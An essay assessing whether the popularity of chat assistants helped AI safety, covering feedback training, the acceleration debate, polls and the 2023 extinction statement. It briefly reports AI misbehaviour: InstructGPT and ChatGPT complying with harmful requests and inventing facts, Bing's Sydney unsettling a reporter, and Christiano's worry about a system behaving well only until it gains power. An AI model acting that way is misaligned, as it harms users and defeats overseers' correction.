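# Did the popularity of chat assistants help AI safety? Public attention, government action and funding weighed against faster AI development

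## Chat assistants, human feedback and the argument over their effects

A chat assistant is a language model that a company sells or offers to the public for conversation and help with tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT was the first to find a mass audience, and its best-known rivals are Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. All three depend on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, or feedback training for short). Developers train the model towards answers that people rate highly, usually with a second model that predicts the ratings. Researchers who worried mainly that advanced AI might one day do severe harm did much of the early work on this method.

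Since early 2023, people who share that worry have argued over whether these products helped or hurt. Critics say chat assistants made AI profitable, drew in money and competitors, and so shortened the timeline, the time left until AI systems are powerful enough to transform or endanger society. Defenders say ChatGPT was also followed by public alarm, a statement by leading researchers that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, government institutes that test advanced models, international summits, and new money for safety research. Both sides rely on facts about how developers make a chat assistant and how little the last stage costs.

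### From text predictor to chat assistant

Development starts with pretraining. Developers feed a neural network an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) until it predicts the next word or word-fragment well. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Such a model can continue almost any text, but it may not answer a question. In one hand-picked example from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It produced another question and then a mock-Zen quiz about the flavour of socks, as if it were continuing a strange web page. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, called the pretraining objective misaligned because a likely next word on a web page may not be a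 helpful or safe response to a user.

Their remedy produced a family of models called InstructGPT, and OpenAI later used the same method for ChatGPT. OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to write good answers to prompts. Some of the prompts came from customers trying OpenAI's models through its developer interface, and the contractors made up others. The team then trained GPT-3 further to imitate such answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

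Next came ratings. For about 33,000 prompts the team collected rankings, in which a contractor looked at several model-written answers and put them in order of preference. People cannot rank every answer that a model produces during training, so the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

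P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

The last step is the reinforcement learning that gives the method its name. The assistant model answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, in this case) adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this step. Developers can then repeat the process by collecting new rankings of the improved model's answers and training a new reward model on them.

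The effect on usefulness was large. The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3, which was more than 100 times bigger. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. It did address the question about eating socks, but it accepted the premise and listed theories on why a person might eat one. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

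Ouyang and colleagues concluded from this that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than spending on larger ones. They presented this as an argument for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, but it was just as plainly a commercial argument. They also acknowledged that the method had not made the model safe. In most cases it followed a user's instruction even when that could lead to real harm, and they warned that a model better at following instructions is easier to misuse.

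Human judgement remained hard to scale. Most comparisons in the InstructGPT data were labelled by only one contractor each, because more labels would have cost too much, and the team thought it prohibitively expensive for people to supervise a model on every task it performs. AI feedback partly avoids this problem. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using them. They trained the model on the rewritten answers, then had a model judge which of two answers better fitted a principle. Those judgements replaced all human ratings of harmfulness in the reward model's training data, though people still rated answers for helpfulness.

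Developers save money because a model needs only a moment of computing to make each judgement, while a human contractor has to be paid for their time. They also save when they change their minds about how the assistant should behave, because they can edit the principles and rerun the judgements instead of commissioning new human labels. *Constitutional AI* gives this faster turnaround as one reason for the work. It also gives a safety reason, which was to study how AI systems might help people supervise other AI systems. Like InstructGPT, the work both served a safety aim and made a commercial product cheaper to build.

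### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described it as a close relative of InstructGPT. The main novelty was the training data, which included whole conversations written by human trainers playing both the user and the assistant. The underlying model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training early that year, so OpenAI had the capability months before the public could use it. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, was wordy (partly because trainers preferred long answers), and sometimes complied with harmful requests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it an "early demo of what's possible", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

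OpenAI also gave a safety rationale for releasing a product with known faults. Under an approach it called iterative deployment, the company would release a system, gather users' reports, and apply the lessons to the next, more capable system. It hoped in particular that users would help it find "novel risks". Six months later, Critch expressed a similar but broader hope, which concerned what society would learn rather than what OpenAI would learn.

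ChatGPT grew faster than almost any earlier consumer product. OpenAI announced a million users after five days, and the bank UBS estimated about 100 million monthly users for January 2023. Both figures appear in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ITHome (IT之家). TikTok had taken nine months to reach 100 million and Instagram two and a half years, according to Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events*. Other companies responded within weeks. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, announced ChatGPT-powered features for its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, and Anthropic launched Claude. Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini, followed a week after that. In September 2026 OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

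### The charge against feedback training

The charge stings because AI safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback. One of them, Paul Christiano, told much of the history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a forum post of January 2023. He had first written about the idea in 2015 and began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it towards the actions they rated highly. He did not think this would be enough, because consequences are hard to judge and a system that behaved well only until it had the power to do otherwise could cause trouble too fast for anyone to correct it. But most researchers he spoke to dismissed training on expensive human judgements as impractical, so they took no interest in those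 deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic version working so that the field could move on to fixing its flaws.

The first experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI the year before, started a larger team to apply the method to language models. Christiano later took over the team, and some of its members, working under Ryan Lowe, put the results into production. That work led to InstructGPT, and Christiano is a co-author of the InstructGPT paper.

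Christiano acknowledged the argument against his own work, that feedback training makes AI systems "more useful and profitable, hastening progress towards dangerous capabilities". He rejected it, mainly because he thought the time lost was very small. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, defended the argument in the comments. He said feedback training was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and therefore most of the reason for ChatGPT's success. He argued that earlier chatbots had failed commercially because their makers could not stop them from saying embarrassing things, that feedback training gave companies that control, and that ChatGPT then set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He also did not accept that somebody else would have developed the method anyway. He knew of no other laboratory focused on capabilities that had built its own feedback-training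 operation, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

Two of these points need qualifying. Christiano replied that GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT grew out of, was significantly more capable than GPT-3, so feedback training was not solely responsible for ChatGPT's effects, good or bad. OpenAI was also not the only company using human feedback, as The Decoder noted at the launch. Google's sister company DeepMind had recently introduced Sparrow, a chatbot trained with the same technique. This gives the defence only limited support, because Irving had by then moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, and the technique was spreading partly with the safety researchers who had developed it.

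Besides complaining about speed, Habryka expected AI to become much harder to regulate with Microsoft and Google both committed to it. Another commenter under Christiano's post expected regulation to become easier. The commenter argued that very large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals more, and that a burst of startling products might make the public more willing to support regulation and take the more extreme AI scenarios seriously. The exchange began within about two months of ChatGPT's release, when nobody involved had much evidence yet.

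### Critch's reply

The best-known version of the reply is Andrew Critch's *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), where "x-safety" means safety from existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival. Critch had by then spent about twelve years on such risks and had been the first full-time employee of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. He judged that OpenAI had on balance reduced the risk from AI, mainly because it released products in a "helpful-yet-fallible form". People use a product that is helpful, so they form their view of AI from experience instead of films. Because the product is also fallible, they see it go wrong while the stakes are low. A society with both kinds of experience can discuss AI in concrete terms, and Critch expected that it would soon discuss AI risk that way too.

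He also credited OpenAI's public testimony, especially to the United States Congress, with helping people to face the danger. In doing so, he explicitly compared the actual situation with one in which the public had less access to OpenAI's products and testimony, or in which OpenAI did not exist.

Critch held this view despite being pessimistic about AI. He had signed the open letter of early 2023 that called for a pause on giant AI experiments, and he wanted federal sanctions on Microsoft for reckless deployment, so he did not welcome every alarming product. He put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20%, and at under 10% without a major international effort to regulate AI. Futures without that effort therefore account for fewer than 10 of the 20 percentage points, and more than half of the chance he gave humanity depended on regulation. Someone with those beliefs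 would put a high value on anything that helps the public and governments take AI risk seriously, possibly enough to accept some lost time.

As evidence, though, the post offers very little. The central claim is one sentence in a long list of opinions, and Critch did not say how much the public discussion had changed or what it had cost. He also spoke only of discussion. The version that people now set against the charge of acceleration (the amount by which an event shortens the timeline) goes further, and counts institutions and money among the gains. Written out, it has three premises:

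1. Chat assistants caused the rise in public and official attention to AI risk.
2. That attention became lasting policy and lasting money for safety.
3. The acceleration was small enough, or the gains were large enough, for the gains to outweigh it.

If all three premises hold, the products helped safety more than they hurt it. The first is a causal claim, which the order of events cannot establish, as critics of Critch quickly objected. The second can fail even if the first is true, since governments and donors may lose interest. The third requires comparing a safety institute or a research grant with a month of lost time, and there is no agreed unit for doing so.

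The premises also constrain one another. If ChatGPT succeeded mainly because its website was free and convenient, and feedback training added little, then the researchers who developed the technique bear little blame for the acceleration of AI development, but they can also claim little credit for the alarm that ChatGPT caused. If feedback training made the product viable, as Habryka argued, they are largely responsible for both. A defender cannot assume that the technique mattered little when assessing the harm and a lot when assessing the benefit. The following sections examine the three premises in turn.

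## What it takes to say that chat assistants caused the attention

Someone who says that chat assistants caused the rise in attention to AI risk could mean any of three things:

1. Attention rose after the products came out.
2. Attention rose earlier than it would have without the products.
3. Attention grew larger, or took a different form, because of the products.

Hardly anyone disputes the order of events. Capelouto (2023) wrote in *ChatGPT turns 1 today* that ChatGPT had led to an "arms race" among the technology giants and had sparked calls for AI development to slow down. The order of events doesn't prove this causal claim, because the dates would be the same if the calls had been coming anyway. A defender of chat assistants has to show that the products had a counterfactual effect, meaning that the timing of the attention, or its size and form, would have been different without them.

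### An alarm that would have come anyway

A commenter on Critch's post passed on an objection from a private chat, which was that an event can cause something good that would have happened without it. Suppose OpenAI had never released GPT-4, and other companies, under less pressure, had slowed down too. Some company would eventually have released a product that scared the public. The scare would have come later, but AI would have been no more advanced by then, and safety researchers would have had just as long to prepare. If so, the release of GPT-4 can't be credited with the scare, which would have happened anyway, but it did make the race faster.

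A little algebra shows what the objection depends on. Let *d* be the time by which a product brought the alarm forward, and *a* the acceleration it caused. Without the product, the alarm would have come *d* later and powerful AI would have come *a* later. The product therefore changes the warning time, which runs from the alarm to the arrival of powerful AI, by this amount:

change in warning time = d − a

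Getting public attention six months earlier gives society five extra months of warning if powerful AI arrives one month earlier, but none if powerful AI also arrives six months earlier.

Another participant described two deliberately unrealistic worlds at the ends of this range. In one, powerful AI arrives once computing gets cheap enough, whatever anyone invents in the meantime, so *a* is zero and an early chatbot serves only as a warning. In the other, progress is a fixed sequence of inventions, and reaching one early brings all the later ones forward too, so *a* equals *d* and the early alarm gains nothing. This participant thought the real world was closer to the second. Critch had complained in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* that the heavy criticism of OpenAI amounted to "shooting the messenger". The participant thought that crediting OpenAI with the alarm was the opposite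 mistake, because OpenAI had helped to cause the bad news it delivered.

### What the rivals had ready

The size of *d* depends on which products were close to release in November 2022, and the closest was another OpenAI product. *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters story in Daily Sabah, reports that some OpenAI employees were already working on a "super-assistant", and that officials had at one point considered launching it alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. The story relies on four unnamed people, and OpenAI may never have firmly planned the March launch. But GPT-4 already existed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that it finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's launch, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical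 Report* (2023) confirms that the company then used feedback training on it. If OpenAI had not hurried, the first popular chat assistant might well have appeared about three and a half months later, built on a stronger model.

This supports an argument Christiano made before GPT-4 came out. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he attributed ChatGPT's impact to a large gap between what language models could do and what people thought they could do. He wrote that people had not noticed the progress since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. He expected the gap to close eventually, and "probably at the GPT-4 release" if ChatGPT had not closed it first. On that view, *d* is only a few months, so ChatGPT added at most a few months of warning, even if it did not speed up AI development at all.

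Google also had a chatbot, LaMDA, which the public could not use freely. People had heard of it in June 2022, when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that it was sentient. At a staff meeting about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, employees asked whether Google had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to a CNBC report cited in The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Three years later, Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. He added that the chatbot still had many problems in late 2022 and that releasing it then would have been risky.

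The reader who passed on the objection to Critch made a similar guess, that Google and others were about six months from releases of their own. That may be too short for Google. Pichai had an obvious reason in 2025 to describe his company as nearly ready, whereas in 2022 he and Dean argued to staff for caution and gave no date. Google also had commercial reasons to wait, since a chatbot that answers a question gives people less reason to click around the web or return to Google. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* pointed out that these reasons weakened once a competitor appeared, because waiting now risked losing the market and ChatGPT would absorb criticism that Google would otherwise have faced. Mollman (2023) reported that by early March 2023 Google employees were pressing Pichai for a plan after a "demoralizing" demonstration of Bard. Bard's release that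 month is therefore evidence of how fast Google could move under pressure from ChatGPT and Bing. Without that pressure, Google might have taken a good deal longer.

Anthropic would have been even less likely to alarm the public independently. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between its model and the best publicly available one had narrowed, so the public would already have seen similar abilities in other companies' models.

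Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said on a podcast that Anthropic had waited because it feared starting an arms race, and that by waiting "probably the world gained a few months", as NDTV reported in 2026. If Critch is right that an early, fallible chatbot helps the world by warning it, then Anthropic withheld that help for at least half a year. For the delay to have been good overall, as Amodei suggests, the time lost through a release must matter more than the warning it gives. The delay may also have gained less time than he suggests, since rumours of the unreleased product helped to hurry ChatGPT out.

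Anthropic has since tried separating a warning from a product launch. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* describes how, in April 2026, the company published a 244-page account of a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from general release because of its hacking ability. This is weak evidence about 2022, because by 2026 people had used chat assistants for more than three years and could take a written warning about an unreleased one seriously. In the summer of 2022 they had only Lemoine's word about LaMDA, and the press was sceptical.

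All these estimates assume that OpenAI exists and launches its assistant later. Critch also compared the actual world with one without OpenAI, which changes the answer a great deal. A participant in the discussion guessed that ChatGPT-like systems would have arrived three to seven years later if OpenAI had not bet on scaling up GPT-2 and on feedback training, but called this eyeballing and was not very confident in it. Anthropic cannot serve as a substitute in that scenario, because several of its founders led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI. Seven years seems long, given LaMDA. A bigger *d* does not by itself count in OpenAI's favor, since a world without the company would probably also have reached powerful AI later.

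### Whether slower releases would have alarmed anyone

The argument so far assumes that the attention would have been just as great if it had come later. The reader who guessed six months doubted this. Without ChatGPT, and without Bing, GPT-4 and others following so quickly, the reader thought people might have adjusted to each small improvement and never become alarmed. If so, chat assistants increased the attention as well as bringing it forward, and the formula above understates their value.

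The years before ChatGPT offer some support. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 and its successors through its developer interface since 2020. It released one of these, text-davinci-003, a few days before ChatGPT, and a commenter under Christiano's post judged the two about equally capable. Specialists followed these models, but most other people did not. So a given level of capability does not produce a given level of alarm, and the objection to Critch is too quick if it assumes otherwise. Ease of use also mattered, and even OpenAI misjudged how much. Willison (2023), a programmer and widely read blogger, quoted an account from *The Atlantic* of a staff betting pool on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, a tenth of the number OpenAI announced after five days. Since OpenAI's own staff did not foresee the reaction to ChatGPT, nobody can be sure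 that a different launch would have drawn the same reaction.

But the alternative that the Reuters story describes would not have been gradual. OpenAI would have introduced the public to a chat assistant and GPT-4 at once, a bigger jump than the one people experienced. Defenders of the releases sometimes warn of an overhang, in which capability builds up unnoticed and society then adopts it abruptly. Christiano used this argument to defend feedback training. It conflicts with the fear that delay would have made everyone complacent. A delay might have produced a smooth series of small steps or one sudden shock, but not both, so a defender cannot credit ChatGPT with preventing both.

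Another difficulty is that the gradual-release reply credits a burst of releases, and much of that burst was the race that critics complain about. According to an article carried by the AI Now Institute, a policy-research organisation in New York, ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment". One participant in the Critch discussion accepted the connection and asked whether public concern was even possible without the hype and the investment, since the hype seemed to be a large part of what worried people. It may not have been possible. In that case, anyone who makes the reply can show that the products increased the alarm only by admitting that they also sped up the race, and the two effects have to be weighed together.

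### Advocacy groups and their funders

Some critics deny that chat assistants deserve the main credit or blame for the alarm. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, argued in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* that a well-funded network had spent years preparing it. By her count, organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy supplied most of it. Within the network, the Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and the Center for AI Safety organised that year's open letter on extinction. Weiss-Blatt regards the fear of extinction as an extreme ideology that spread from the press to politicians through lobbying.

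Her chronology is more useful than her polemic, and it allows the products a large role in causing the attention. After ChatGPT's launch, she recalls, the press first argued about copyright in AI-generated images and about students cheating on essays. In her account, the turning point came in February 2023, when Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney. Microsoft's chief technology officer called it one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history. The pause letter of 22 March then asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which had been released eight days earlier.

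Funding that began in 2014 cannot explain on its own why attention surged in early 2023. The advocates had been at work for years by then, including Critch, who had co-founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the funders on Weiss-Blatt's list. A popular product that people could try for themselves explains the timing much better, but it does not explain why so much of the attention focused on extinction. ChatGPT by itself seems to have prompted a debate about homework. Advocates did much to shape the attention by supplying the arguments, the organisations and the wording of the letters.

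Nobody can divide the credit between trigger and groundwork into shares that add up to 100%. A commenter under Christiano's post gave the example of a successful company with two founders, neither of whom would have started it without the other. Each founder's counterfactual effect is therefore the whole company. The same is true of the letters if they needed both a startling product and an organised movement, so proving that one was necessary would not show that the other was unnecessary.

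The groundwork also makes it less likely that the attention depended on ChatGPT in particular. A network with its arguments ready could have used the next startling product, such as GPT-4, in much the same way. Weiss-Blatt's evidence therefore supports the critics who say that the alarm was coming anyway, though most of them belong to the movement she attacks.

Bing also raises an awkward question for Critch. A participant in the discussion asked whether, if fallible products help society see the danger, Microsoft deserves more praise than OpenAI for releasing something worse. Another replied that the public could dismiss Bing as a rushed job, whereas ChatGPT's failure ought to be more worrying because it looked like a serious attempt at safety. That person admitted to not having checked this impression with any ordinary users. Roose's readership, however, suggests that a badly behaved chatbot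 could hold the public's attention.

### Sharing out credit and blame

The credit or blame due to the researchers who developed feedback training depends on how much the technique added to the products' popularity. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to it. Christiano thought OpenAI could have had very similar success by training the model to imitate good conversations, without a reward model. Another commenter gave most of the credit to a free and convenient website.

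The best comparison available at the time was between two of OpenAI's developer models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate its own highly rated answers, and had trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model, the full method behind InstructGPT. Christiano had seen head-to-head tests in which the newer model was only modestly better. The comparison is imperfect because the two models may have differed in other ways. Average quality may also be the wrong thing to measure. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, argued that a company can sell a chatbot only if it holds up when hostile users try to make it misbehave, and that scores on tame test questions are a poor guide to this.

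Whatever the true share is, it applies to both sides of the account. Let *s* be the share of the popularity that came from feedback training, *B* the benefits that flowed from the popularity, and *C* the costs. The technique's part in the result is then

s × (B − C)

Lowering *s* from 50% to 5% makes the technique matter a tenth as much, but it cannot turn a harm into a benefit. Christiano's defence is consistent with this. He said feedback training played a small role in ChatGPT's success, and he justified his research mainly by the later safety research it made possible, a justification that does not depend on ChatGPT being popular.

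The symmetry covers only effects that run through popularity, and feedback training may also have changed how alarming the products were. Habryka pointed to Gwern's guess that Sydney had not gone through feedback training at all. Christiano accepted that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, though he thought careful imitation of good answers would have done much better. If Gwern's guess is right, the chatbot that most frightened newspaper readers lacked the technique. Feedback training made assistants polite enough to sell, but something other than politeness unsettled Roose. A defender could still give the technique some indirect credit for Sydney by arguing that ChatGPT's success encouraged Microsoft to hurry, but would then have to accept that the technique started a race.

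AI feedback came too late to have caused the attention of early 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both relied on human feedback. Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* in December 2022, after ChatGPT had become popular, and Claude was released on the same day as GPT-4, about a month after Roose's story. Anthropic could have influenced the start of the alarm only through the rumour that hurried OpenAI in November. That rumour was about a competing chatbot, and OpenAI would have had the same reason to hurry however Anthropic had trained it.

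So AI feedback can't be credited with the first alarm or blamed for the first race. Its benefits and harms came later. Anthropic identified a possible harm in March 2023, when it listed the reduced need for human feedback among the early signs of a loop in which AI speeds up AI research. It also acknowledged that it could not have developed the method without earlier work on human feedback, so the people who did that work share some responsibility for the effects of AI feedback, good or bad.

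## Public concern and the 2023 statements by experts

Americans and Britons worry more about AI than they did before ChatGPT. Estimating how much of that worry chat assistants caused requires polls that asked similar samples the same question before and after November 2022. Such polls are scarce, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that most surveys of opinion on AI capture a single moment. Pew, Monmouth University and YouGov did repeat some questions, and their results suggest that different worries grew at different times.

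### The same questions before and after the launch

Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, has asked adults since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited, and in the wave of 12–18 December 2022, 38% were. By the next wave, which began on 31 July 2023, the share had risen to 52%, and it has changed little since. Pew worded the 2021 question slightly differently, describing AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, but it used the same wording in the 2022 and 2023 waves, between which the share rose 14 points.

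The December wave began 12 days after ChatGPT's launch and a week after OpenAI announced its first million users. Few respondents can have tried the product by then, so ChatGPT may still have caused the later rise. The flat result suggests only that the launch alone did not immediately alarm the public. Over the next seven months, large numbers of Americans started using ChatGPT, read about Bing's unsettling chatbot, saw GPT-4 released and heard repeated public warnings. Pew did not measure concern in between, so its figures cannot separate the effect of the products from that of the warnings.

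Worry about extinction may have started to grow earlier. In late January 2023, Monmouth University (2023) telephoned 805 American adults and repeated questions from April 2015. The share very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% to 55%. The 2023 poll had a margin of error of 5.7 points. Other opinions hardly changed. In 2023, 41% expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 42% in 2015, and 73% expected it to hurt jobs and the economy, compared with 72%.

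The two polls were eight years apart, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came in ChatGPT's first two months. Six in ten respondents had heard of products like ChatGPT. But people who had heard little or nothing about recent AI developments were about as worried about extinction as people who had heard a lot. If news of ChatGPT had caused the worry, one would expect those who had heard a lot to be more worried.

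YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022, then rose to 17% about 15 months later, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023). No other cause on the list gained. The share who expected an extinction event in their own lifetime stayed at around 10%.

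Responses to a second British polling question suggest a smaller role for ChatGPT. In 2016, 27% of respondents thought the government should be making contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. By early 2022 the share was about 44%, which YouGov described as the biggest change on any threat in that survey. It reached 64% in 2023. Nearly half of the 37-point rise therefore came before ChatGPT existed, although that part took more than five years and the rest took 15 months.

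YouGov has also asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might end the human race. These polls began in April 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so they can show whether concern lasted but not how ChatGPT changed it. In the April poll, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% in November 2023, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). MarketingProfs, a marketing trade site, reported 36% a year later. YouGov (2025) recorded 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June, and YouGov (2026) recorded 45% the following spring.

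| Date | Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (US) | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (US) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | – |
| December 2022 | 38% | – |
| April 2023 | – | 46% |
| August 2023 | 52% | – |
| November 2023 | – | 43% |
| August 2024 | 51% | – |
| November–December 2024 | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 43% |
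| April 2026 | – | 45% |
| June 2026 | 52% | – |

Concern about extinction fell and then recovered almost to its spring 2023 level. The later YouGov samples were much smaller, around 1,100 people with a margin of error of about 4 points, but both changes are too large to dismiss as noise.

Neither series shows concern rising steadily as people used the products more. ChatGPT's audience has multiplied since early 2023, yet the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited has stayed at its mid-2023 level, partly because age groups moved in opposite directions. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, but fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

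The number of people who appear to fear extinction also depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question. In a Reuters poll of spring 2023, 61% of American adults agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, according to HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity*. That is well above YouGov's 46% from about the same time and the 17% of Britons who picked AI from a list of possible catastrophes. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, had earlier asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. Changes in the answers to one unchanged question are therefore better evidence of what people believe than any single percentage.

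### The spring of 2023

Human extinction from AI became a major public subject in the eleven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, which warned of "potentially catastrophic effects on society" and asked for a six-month halt to the development of more powerful systems. Its signatories included Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak (Meyer 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). On 29 March *Time* magazine published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic and longest-serving writers on AI risk, arguing that AI development should be shut down. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped to found the modern field, left Google to warn freely about AI. The extinction-risk statement followed on 30 May.

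A researcher in AI governance who reviewed the period later that year attributed the rapid rise in interest mainly to GPT-4 and these four events. So extinction became a prominent topic more than three months after ChatGPT's launch, and almost immediately after GPT-4's.

The delay weakens the case that ChatGPT in particular raised the alarm about extinction. It weakens the case for chat assistants in general less, since most people first used GPT-4 through one. But if OpenAI had held back its first assistant until the GPT-4 launch, as it reportedly considered doing, the release that set off the extinction debate would still have come in the same month. So *d*, the time by which ChatGPT brought the alarm forward, could be close to zero for extinction, even if it was several months for worries about homework.

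A defender can answer that GPT-4 needed an audience. By March, tens of millions of people had talked to ChatGPT, so a letter about systems "more powerful than GPT-4" meant more to them than it could have a year earlier. The British figures give this some support, since the share of Britons who counted AI among the most likely causes of extinction rose by only 2 points from 2016 to early 2022, although advocates were warning about it throughout. Still, an OpenAI assistant released with GPT-4 would have found an audience before long, and the letters might have come in the summer instead of the spring. That would make *d* a few months, as Christiano's argument implied.

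Whatever caused the rise in Google searches about AI extinction risk, it was brief. Searches fell after the spring and were returning to their earlier average by late 2023. The worry people reported in polls lasted longer.

### The extinction-risk statement

The Center for AI Safety wrote the statement and kept it to 22 words. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority", along with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, explained that a longer text can bury its main message and that people might object to its details.

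Because the statement was short, people who had stayed away from the pause letter signed it. Altman had criticised that letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed, but he signed the new statement. So did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, also signed. The hundreds of signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China and Russia, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*. Some had no stake in AI, such as the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. Musk and Wozniak, who had signed the pause letter, did not sign the statement, and neither did anyone from Meta.

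The text contains no policy, no date, no call for a pause and no account of how AI might cause extinction. Meyer thought this was a large part of its appeal to company leaders, because the statement made their technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing. That suspicion is reasonable about the executives, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of academics signed, or why the environmentalist Bill McKibben did. McKibben told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one such problem in time. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, responded within days, so the statement reached governments even though it contained no specific request.

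The case that chat assistants led to the statement would be stronger if signatories said the products had changed their minds. In a remark quoted by the Center for AI Safety, Hinton said he had thought that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" and no longer did. He did not say there why he had changed his mind, and he worked at Google until that spring, so public chatbots were not his only exposure to the technology. Anthropic's leaders cannot have become concerned because of ChatGPT, since they had held Claude back months before ChatGPT's release for fear of starting a race. For people who were already concerned, the products could only have changed how likely others were to listen.

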